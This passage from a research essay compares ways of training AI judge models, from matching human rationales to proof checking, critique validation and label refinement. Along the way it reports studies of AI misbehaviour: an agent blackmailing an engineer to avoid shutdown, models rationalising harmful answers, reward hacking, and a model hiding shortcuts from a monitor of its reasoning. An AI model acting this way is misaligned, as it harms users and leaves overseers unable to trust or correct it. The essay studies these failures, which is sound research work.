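The seven flaws don't include being wrong, so a reason that points to a particular line of code counts as evidence-grounded even if it misdescribes that line. A better test is whether somebody else can use the critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro as an editor. For each question, they selected two answers, had each judge write critiques of them, and told the editor to base its changes only on those critiques. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the edited programs solved 87.2 per cent of the problems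 with the RM-NLHF judge's critiques and 82.3 per cent with those of the outcome-supervised judge, a difference of eight problems out of 164. On maths problems, the scores were 68.4 and 67.0 per cent respectively. The critiques seem to have become more useful, but by much less than the change in their wording might suggest.

### Do the standards carry over to other subjects?

As described earlier, the Qwen team's combined reward raised rationale consistency by 12 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 1.4 points on creative-writing pairs from other annotators. This suggests that the judge mostly learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

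The result looks better when compared with outcome supervision. The judge trained on reasons beat the outcome-supervised judge by 16 points on HelpSteer3 and by 8.5 points on creative writing. About half of its advantage therefore carried over to creative writing, though mostly because the outcome-supervised judge had got worse.

Rationale consistency is also an imperfect measure of standards, because it counts the reasons a judge shares with the annotators. A judge might cite evidence just as carefully as they do and still score low because it cites different evidence. To test whether the standards transfer, researchers would need to compare the kinds of reasons the judge gives on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and check whether those reasons are true.

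Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested transfer by training their auxiliary model, MetaRM, on the other datasets as well as on HelpSteer3's human critiques. For the other datasets, the target scores depended only on whether the verdict was right. The resulting judge averaged 63.3 over seven tests, compared with a reported 64.8 when MetaRM was trained only on HelpSteer3. They concluded that the human critiques transferred well by themselves. But the 64.8 appears to be an error. The listed scores average 63.4, so the two versions did about equally well. The extra training on verdicts evidently wasn't needed, but the comparison doesn't show that it did any harm.

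### Teaching a model why

Developers face a similar choice when they teach an assistant to follow rules. They can only show it good behavior, or also explain why the behavior is good. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Researchers have since run experiments to try to measure how much the explanations contribute.

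The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional situations that tempt an AI agent to do something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team generated about 10,000 similar situations in which the model behaved well and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them, but the rate of harmful behavior in their tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

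The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about rules, honesty and the role of AI agents. They removed this instruction before training and again kept only the examples of good behavior. The new responses were more likely to explain why the harmful option was wrong, and training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The earlier examples also showed the model resisting temptation, so showing the behavior was much less effective than showing it with good reasons.

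Those training situations closely resembled the tests, so they show little about transfer. Another dataset is better evidence, because in it a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model is never tempted. This dataset worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of harmful behavior was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

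The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The reasons also came from a model, not people. Even so, the experiment supports the idea that reasons can teach something that applies to unfamiliar situations.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit. They trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on three versions of the same five rules. One version gave no reasons. Another said that the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from American interests, explaining for example that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. All three models learned to do this at similar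 rates and differed little in tests of dishonesty and other misbehavior.

The disagreement has several possible explanations. Khursheed and colleagues trained each version only once, and the patriotic reason does little to help a model decide what counts as serious harm. Their experiment was also harsher, because it rewarded the model for breaking its rules. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training encourages it. Khursheed and colleagues also describe a study by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

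A gain from adding reasons can also have little to do with their content. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model on maths answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3 per cent of those answers. When each training answer began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5 per cent. When each began instead with the statement that this was one question from a larger set of problems, the rate still rose to 62.5 per cent, and the researchers don't know why. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates as low as 21.5 per cent.

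The relevant sentence clearly worked best, although it stated a policy without justifying it. The irrelevant sentence shows why comparing training with and without reasons can mislead. The judge experiments have this weakness because none of them includes a control with irrelevant text.

The researchers used a better control when they trained a model to care about animal welfare. They compared responses that cited animals' suffering with responses that made the same practical recommendations for ordinary reasons, such as convenience. Training on the responses that cited suffering led to more concern for animals on new questions, so the content of the reasons mattered.

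They also found that training on responses rewritten with fuller reasons by another model, GPT-4.1, lowered the student's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, more than training on responses the student had rewritten itself. Annotators' notes are also written by someone other than the model being trained, which may partly explain why fine-tuning on them made the smaller of Li and colleagues' judges worse. A judge that writes its own reasons and is rewarded for likeness should avoid some of this loss.

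### When people don't know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can say why they made a choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

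An annotator may prefer an answer because it is longer but justify the choice by citing a factual error in the other one. A model judge trained on the annotator's verdicts and rationales could learn to favor long answers while writing about facts, and its rationales would hide the bias from anyone who read them. A model's account of its own reasoning can be just as incomplete, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns.

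This is a strong objection to treating a rationale as a record of how the annotator decided, but a weaker one to using rationales to teach standards. If the factual slip is real, the note is still a good example of a reason, whatever swayed the annotator. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by drawing on common ideas about what would plausibly lead someone to make them. Such explanations are unreliable evidence of what caused a choice but reasonable evidence of what people consider good grounds for it, which is what the judge is supposed to learn.

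Developers still have to deal with the hidden preference in the verdicts. They can show the answers in a different order to different annotators and check whether a judge favors the longer answer when the shorter one is better.

### Learning the form without the checking

A judge could also learn to write like a careful person without being careful. It might name a line number, quote a phrase and state a fault without checking anything. The models trained by Khursheed and colleagues show such a gap between words and conduct. When asked to explain their choices, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the model with patriotic rules cited benefits to America. Each had learned to state the reason it was taught, but the difference between those reasons had little effect on what the models did.

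The models even used the rules to excuse harmful answers. By the end of the training that rewarded such answers, 92 per cent of those from the models that had learned the rules followed an argument that the rules didn't apply. One argument was that a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". The figure was only 34 per cent for the original gpt-oss-20b after the same training, and that model often gave no justification at all. A judge that has learned human standards might likewise use them to defend a verdict it reached some other way.

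Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, give a general reason why rewards may fail to teach a standard. They argue that a reward can represent a rule only as a penalty for breaking it, and that training applies this penalty only when it detects a violation. A model that always follows the rule therefore gets no more reward than one that follows it only when training would detect a violation. They compare the second model to a driver who slows down only near speed cameras.

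For a judge, the rule might be to check every date. If annotators usually check the dates of battles and ignore the dates of treaties, a judge that does the same scores as high in training as one that checks both. Asking the judge to write about why checking dates matters doesn't solve the problem, because training scores that writing too.

Baum and colleagues' argument is about what training favors, and they accept that a model might still come to follow a rule consistently. They also say that the idea of a price doesn't apply to fine-tuning on examples, which is how Kutasov and colleagues got most of their results. But they point out that such examples don't show how the model behaves when nobody would notice a violation.

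They believe that no behavioral test can settle how a model acts when unobserved. The problem seems more manageable for judges than for the autonomous agents they mainly worry about. Developers can plant errors in ordinary answers, including kinds that annotators tend to ignore, and count how many the judge finds. As long as the judge can't tell planted errors from real ones, the count should be a fair guide to how carefully it checks.

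### When training changes only what a model writes

Rewarding a model for what it writes about its decisions can also make its writing less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives an example from a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

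During the run, terms associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

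If the signs of cheating are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

Rationale supervision also puts pressure on what a model writes, so it can reward a judge that relies on length for citing accuracy instead. However, the pressure in Google's run fell on the reasoning that developers use to see how a model reaches its decisions, whereas a judge's rationale can be written separately from its reasoning. RM-NLHF, for example, scores only the final critique, not the reasoning before it. Khursheed and colleagues also left their models' private reasoning out of the reward.

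Keeping a judge's private reasoning separate from its final rationale lets developers compare the two, though it doesn't make the rationale honest. If the private reasoning mentions only length and the rationale mentions only a wrong date, developers have reason to suspect the judge never checked the date. The comparison becomes less useful if training on the final rationale also influences the private reasoning, which can happen because the same model writes both.

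### Standards for any argument and habits for human work

Some standards in annotators' notes would apply to any argument, however advanced, while others are shortcuts that work because the annotators and the writers they judge have similar abilities. The table gives examples of both.

| What a judge might learn | When annotators understand the work | When the work is beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Say exactly where a fault is | Readers can check it quickly | A specialist or a program can still check it |
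| Compare both answers on the same point | Prevents one-sided praise | Remains useful |
| Put the most serious fault first | Saves readers' time | Remains useful, but annotators may not know which fault is most serious |
| Mark down steps that are hard to follow | Often catches bluffing | Penalizes correct steps that few people understand |
| Trust a claim that a quick search confirms | Catches many factual errors | Favors common beliefs over new discoveries |
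| Treat tidy work as careful work | Sometimes a useful clue | Tells the judge little, since models write tidily whether or not they are right |

A general standard must also be specific enough to guide behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a Llama model to follow rules it had stated itself. The rules were vague, and the model's behavior became more generic instead of following any particular rule more closely. The model may also have learned to follow its rules only on the training prompts. A judge would probably learn less from being told to be "accurate and thorough" than from a note that points out a wrong date and explains why the date matters.

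Human rationales contain both general standards and human habits, and a reward for matching the rationales doesn't separate the two. A judge might put an error first because it is the most serious, or because annotators usually mention errors of that kind. Both reasons lead to the same reward until the judge notices a more serious error that the annotators missed. Average precision then favors following the annotators.

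Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest that a standard can survive later training on other things, but not training that consistently rewards breaking it. In their experiment with harmful requests, breaking the rules was rewarded only on the disguised requests, which made up fewer than half of the training prompts. An omission that annotators make regularly could therefore weaken a standard even if it affects only a minority of pairs.

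## What could replace human rationales when no annotator is good enough?

Matching human rationales helps only if some annotator can give good reasons. Machine-written references, like most of R-Align's, are limited in the same way by the model that writes them. When nobody can write a reliable reference, a developer has to reward something else, such as a correct result or a criticism that turns out to be valid. The developer still needs a way to judge what is correct or valid, and mistakes in that judgment will matter as much as an annotator's mistakes did.

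### Checking the result and ignoring the reasoning

The rules of the board game Go decide who has won, so a program can learn from results without anyone judging its moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It began with random moves and played millions of games against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. Training then made the network more likely to choose the moves the search favored, and better at predicting the winner.

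The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. A reward for matching expert moves would therefore have favored the weaker player.

Language models can learn from results too, when a program can check their answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct answers in maths, coding and logic, and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on human examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They add that human-written solutions often leave out important steps, such as checking the work. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose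 from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches.

Its reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward didn't depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning. An overseer who can't follow it can judge only the result.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model had also been trained on a great deal of human reasoning before this stage. Guo and colleagues say that its initial training text contained a lot of maths and code, which helped it produce plausible solutions for the reward to select from.

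The method needs a reliable check on the result, and Guo and colleagues concede that one is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For those tasks, they relied on human annotation and on reward models trained on preferences. The final training stage ran for 1,700 steps, and they used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because the model learned to exploit these rewards when trained on them for longer.

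### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check every step as well as the result. In November 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the two formulas also differ only in their signs for larger tables. Yet the determinant is quick to compute, while the best known method for the permanent takes a number of steps that keeps doubling as the table grows. The proofs show that any method of computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications must eventually take more steps than any fixed power of the table's size.

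*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the result and wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. No mathematician had gone through the argument when Anthropic published it. Lean had already verified that each step followed from the ones before, so the proof's correctness didn't depend on anyone's reasons for believing it.

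People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, points out that Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper. If a definition differs or the code contains an extra assumption, every step can be valid and the code can still prove a different theorem. Checking for this means reading the formal statement and its definitions, which is much less work than following the whole proof.

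Lean also can't measure how useful a proof is. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the new results powerful tools for studying how hard computations are, but says their range of application needs more study. A proof checker therefore couldn't replace an annotator who compares two explanations of the same theorem. It also can't check claims that nobody can state formally, such as the claim that a eulogy suits the occasion.

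### Rewarding criticisms that are valid

Outcome supervision trains a judge model by checking only its verdicts against reliable labels. This keeps annotators' mistakes out of the labels, but the judge can still guess the right verdict and give bad reasons for it.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a "verifier" to grade maths proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier lists a proof's flaws and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, the reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's. When a proof was flawed, the verifier could get the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

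The researchers' solution was a "meta-verifier", a second model that checks whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify the score. Mathematical experts graded a set of the verifier's critiques, and the meta-verifier learned to give similar grades. For a critique in the required format, the verifier's reward became

reward = (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's grade

If the expert gives a proof 0, the verifier gives it 0.5 and the meta-verifier grades the verifier's critique at 0.5, the reward is 0.25. Because the meta-verifier doesn't compare the critique with a human one, the verifier can earn credit for finding a real flaw that no person noticed. But the expert's score still limits the reward. If the expert gave a flawed proof 1 and the verifier correctly gives it 0, the reward is 0 even if the critique identifies a real flaw.

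With the new reward, the average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores were no more accurate than before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the rise could come from the verifier exploiting the meta-verifier's mistakes.

In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts' labels with automatic ones. The verifier wrote several independent critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked each reported problem several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If it confirmed no flaws in any critique, the label was 1.

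A flaw that experts would have missed can now determine the label, so the models' ability to recognise flaws, rather than the experts' scores, limits the verdict. If each critique has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of 16 critiques will find it. But if the verifier never recognises flaws of that kind, more critiques won't help, and the flawed proof gets a label of 1. The meta-verifier can't correct this, because it examines only the flaws that the verifier reports.

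The best evidence for the method comes from competitions. The final model, which both writes and checks proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs, so the result doesn't depend on the meta-verifier.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded the model partly for grading its own proofs accurately, which gave it an incentive to report its mistakes. A wrong proof could earn up to 0.24 if the model marked it as wrong, but nothing if the model marked it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1.

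It is less clear how well validity checks work outside mathematics. As described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at recognising sound critiques of chat answers when it could compare them with human notes. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the same test to a small model, GPT-4o-mini, which was right about 73 per cent of the 49 critiques with the notes but only 27 per cent without them, so on its own it would have rewarded wrong critiques more often than right ones. But Sun and colleagues' judges improved after training on models' checks alone, so human notes are not always necessary. A stronger checker might need the notes less, but it still couldn't settle a disagreement about tone by looking up a fact.

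### Rewarding criticisms that improve the answer

A developer can also test a critique by acting on it. An editing model revises the answer with the critique's help, and the critic's reward is the improvement:

reward = quality of the revised answer − quality of the original answer

If a program passes six of ten tests before the revision and nine afterwards, the reward is 0.3. A critic can get this reward by finding a bug that no annotator would have noticed. Inventing a bug usually gets no reward, and the reward falls if the editor breaks working code while trying to fix the invented bug.

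Wang, Wang and colleagues' editing experiment, described earlier, measured improvement of this kind but did not use it for training. The original model solved 62.9 per cent of the maths problems. The score was about four points higher after editing with the outcome-supervised judge's critiques, and the RM-NLHF judge's critiques added only 1.4 points more. Part of the four-point gain seen with both judges may have come from selecting two promising answers before the editing, and part from the editing model's own ability.

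In training, the critic would get credit for the editor's own work. To correct for this, a developer could subtract the improvement that the same editor makes with an empty or irrelevant critique. The critic might also learn to write out the correct answer without saying what was wrong with the original. That would help the editor but not a person deciding whether to trust the answer.

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that better critiques helped a model correct its work. They trained a maths critic to identify the first wrong step in a solution, and its detailed feedback helped another model fix such steps. However, the critic learned from labels for each step, not from the corrections.

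Some of those labels came from a method that judges a step by its consequences. The researchers cut off a wrong solution after each step and had a model complete it several times. They labelled a step as the first mistake if every completion from that step and from later ones was wrong, while more than half of the completions from each earlier step were right. No annotator has to explain the mistake, but the final answer must be known. A correct but difficult step may also be labelled a mistake if the model can't continue from it.

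Both methods work well only where something can measure the final result. To reward criticism of an essay or a business plan, a judge model would have to decide whether the revision was better, which is the ability the developer was trying to train. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, likewise concludes that progress on open-ended tasks is difficult because reliable rewards are harder to obtain. It recommends evaluating the accuracy of the feedback separately from the ability of the model that learns from it, since the feedback can get worse as training continues.

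### Letting people correct the training data

People who can't write a good answer may still recognise one. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses this ability to fix the examples a model learns from. The researchers split a set of unreliable answers into two halves and train a model on each. Each model then answers the questions in the other half, where it is less likely to repeat memorised mistakes. An annotator compares the old and new answers, and the preferred one stays in the data. After replacing at most 15 per cent of the answers, the researchers train a fresh model on the result and repeat the process.

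They compared label refinement with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the annotator's comparisons to adjust the model itself. In four experiments, small models provided both the original answers and the comparisons for larger ones. DPO produced little or no improvement, while label refinement helped every time. Ye and colleagues think that if DPO changes the model a lot, the model learns the annotator's mistakes, but if it changes the model only a little, the mistakes from the original answers remain. Label refinement avoids both problems because each new model starts afresh.

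The method also worked with people. Paid workers spent one or two minutes writing an answer to each of 1,000 instructions, and had up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest" as a kind of natural forest, and another replaced this with a model's explanation of the machine-learning algorithm. Over two rounds, label refinement improved the model more than DPO did, as judged by GPT-4o.

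Performance fell when the researchers replaced answers with the model's without asking an annotator to compare the two, even though models trained on the unreliable answers tend to be more accurate than those answers. The workers accepted fewer model answers in the second round. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may have become too complex to judge quickly, or may no longer have been consistently better.

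The method doesn't require an automatic test, so it can be used on open-ended tasks. Ye and colleagues applied it to answers, but a developer could also apply it to rationales. A judge would propose an alternative to an annotator's note, and a second annotator would choose between the two. An annotator who had overlooked a wrong date could then choose a note that mentions it.

But annotators who share a misconception would replace correct notes with mistaken ones. Splitting the data doesn't prevent this, because both halves contain the same misconception. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that hurried workers may make different mistakes from people who can't do the task.

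### Criticising the critiques

If annotators can't judge a critique, another model can criticise it, and a further model can criticise that, until the disagreement comes down to something a person can check. Debate relies on a similar hope. For example, an annotator who can't grade a long proof may still be able to see that one line divides by zero. Shao and colleagues argue that the task gets easier because confirming a reported flaw takes less skill than finding it. But Saunders and colleagues found that people agreed about critiques no more often than about answers.

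Yang and colleagues used one round of this process to build their training data. A large model criticised each step of a maths solution, then either checked the step in another way or looked for faults in its own first critique. The researchers kept a solution only if the second set of verdicts matched human labels. In the data they kept, the first critique was wrong for 3 per cent of the correct steps and 14 per cent of the incorrect ones, and the second round corrected all of these errors. But because they discarded solutions with wrong second verdicts, these figures don't show how often the second round turned a correct critique into a wrong one.

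More scrutiny can also lead to a worse conclusion. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the sum of four consecutive even numbers, starting with *x*, has to be a perfect square, *y*². The solution includes the claim that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be multiples of 4. An ordinary model accepts this claim. The trained critic examines it at length and rejects it on the grounds that *y* only has to be even. The claim is true, though the researchers present its rejection as a success. The sum is 4*x* + 12, so *y* must be an even number, 2*k*, and *x* equals *k*² − 3. Since *x* is even, *k* must be odd, which makes *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 multiples of 4. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 is 36, so *y* is 6, and the two numbers are 4 and 8. A strict grader might still object that the solution doesn't justify the claim, but none of the critic's checks used the fact that *x* is even.

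Further rounds of checking would help most if their mistakes were independent. Suppose that 20 of every 100 reported flaws are invented, and that a checker rejects 80 per cent of the invented flaws and 10 per cent of the real ones. Of the 76 flaws that remain, 4 are invented, or about 5 per cent. A second checker with the same error rates would reduce this to about 1 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, but would change nothing if it made exactly the same mistakes. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier eventually learned to do the meta-verifier's job too, so its two kinds of check probably make many of the same mistakes.

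### Keeping human reasons as a starting point

A developer can combine human reasons with these other signals by training a model to learn from people first and then from a different reward. AlphaGo Master, a Go program that used human games and hand-designed features, won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, so the human material evidently didn't limit it to human level. That material may still have held it back somewhat, since it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but Silver and colleagues did not test the effects of the games and the features separately.

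DeepSeek-R1 provides a test with a language model. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples in a conversational, human-like style to make its reasoning readable, then returned to rewarding it for correct answers. The table gives percentage scores on two maths competitions and a test of following instructions.

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Following instructions |
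|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, without the examples | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| After fine-tuning on a wider mix of tasks | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the weak maths scores in the second row to the small number of examples. The final model slightly outscored R1-Zero on the AIME but remained nine points behind on the Chinese olympiad. That gap doesn't prove that human-style reasoning did lasting harm, because the two models' training differed in other ways, including a reward for keeping to a single language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

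For judge models, each of the closest existing methods provides part of such a mixture. RM-NLHF combines verdicts with human reasons but gives no credit for a valid reason the annotator left out. DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards valid new criticisms and began with experts' grades, but it doesn't require the verifier to cover the reasons an expert gave. In Li and colleagues' EnGRICH, standards from human critiques were useful only after verdicts had helped adjust them.

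A reward could treat human reasons as a minimum and pay extra for new ones. For a right verdict, it might be

reward = share of the human reasons given + 0.1 × new reasons confirmed − 0.2 × new reasons rejected

In the earlier case, an annotator gives four reasons, and the judge finds all four plus a serious flaw that the annotator missed. Average precision gave this judge 0.68 if it listed the flaw first. The score proposed here would give it 1.1 if a checker confirmed the flaw, wherever it was listed. A judge that gave only the four human reasons would get 1. With these weights, mentioning a doubtful flaw raises the expected score only if the chance of confirmation is above two-thirds, which discourages the judge from inventing flaws. The human reasons should have to pass the same check, or the minimum would include the annotators' mistakes.

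The formula doesn't help when a new flaw reverses the verdict, because the judge would then disagree with the label. A developer could set such pairs aside for a specialist instead of giving the judge a reward of zero. The two parts of the reward might also interfere with each other. Wang, Wang and colleagues blamed conflicting reward signals for the poor results they got when only some training pairs carried their bonus for human-like reasons.

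A fair test would train three identical judges on the same pairs, rewarding one for matching human reasons, one for giving valid reasons, and one for both. Researchers could then plant the kinds of flaws that annotators usually overlook, and count how many each judge finds and how often it reports flaws that aren't there.
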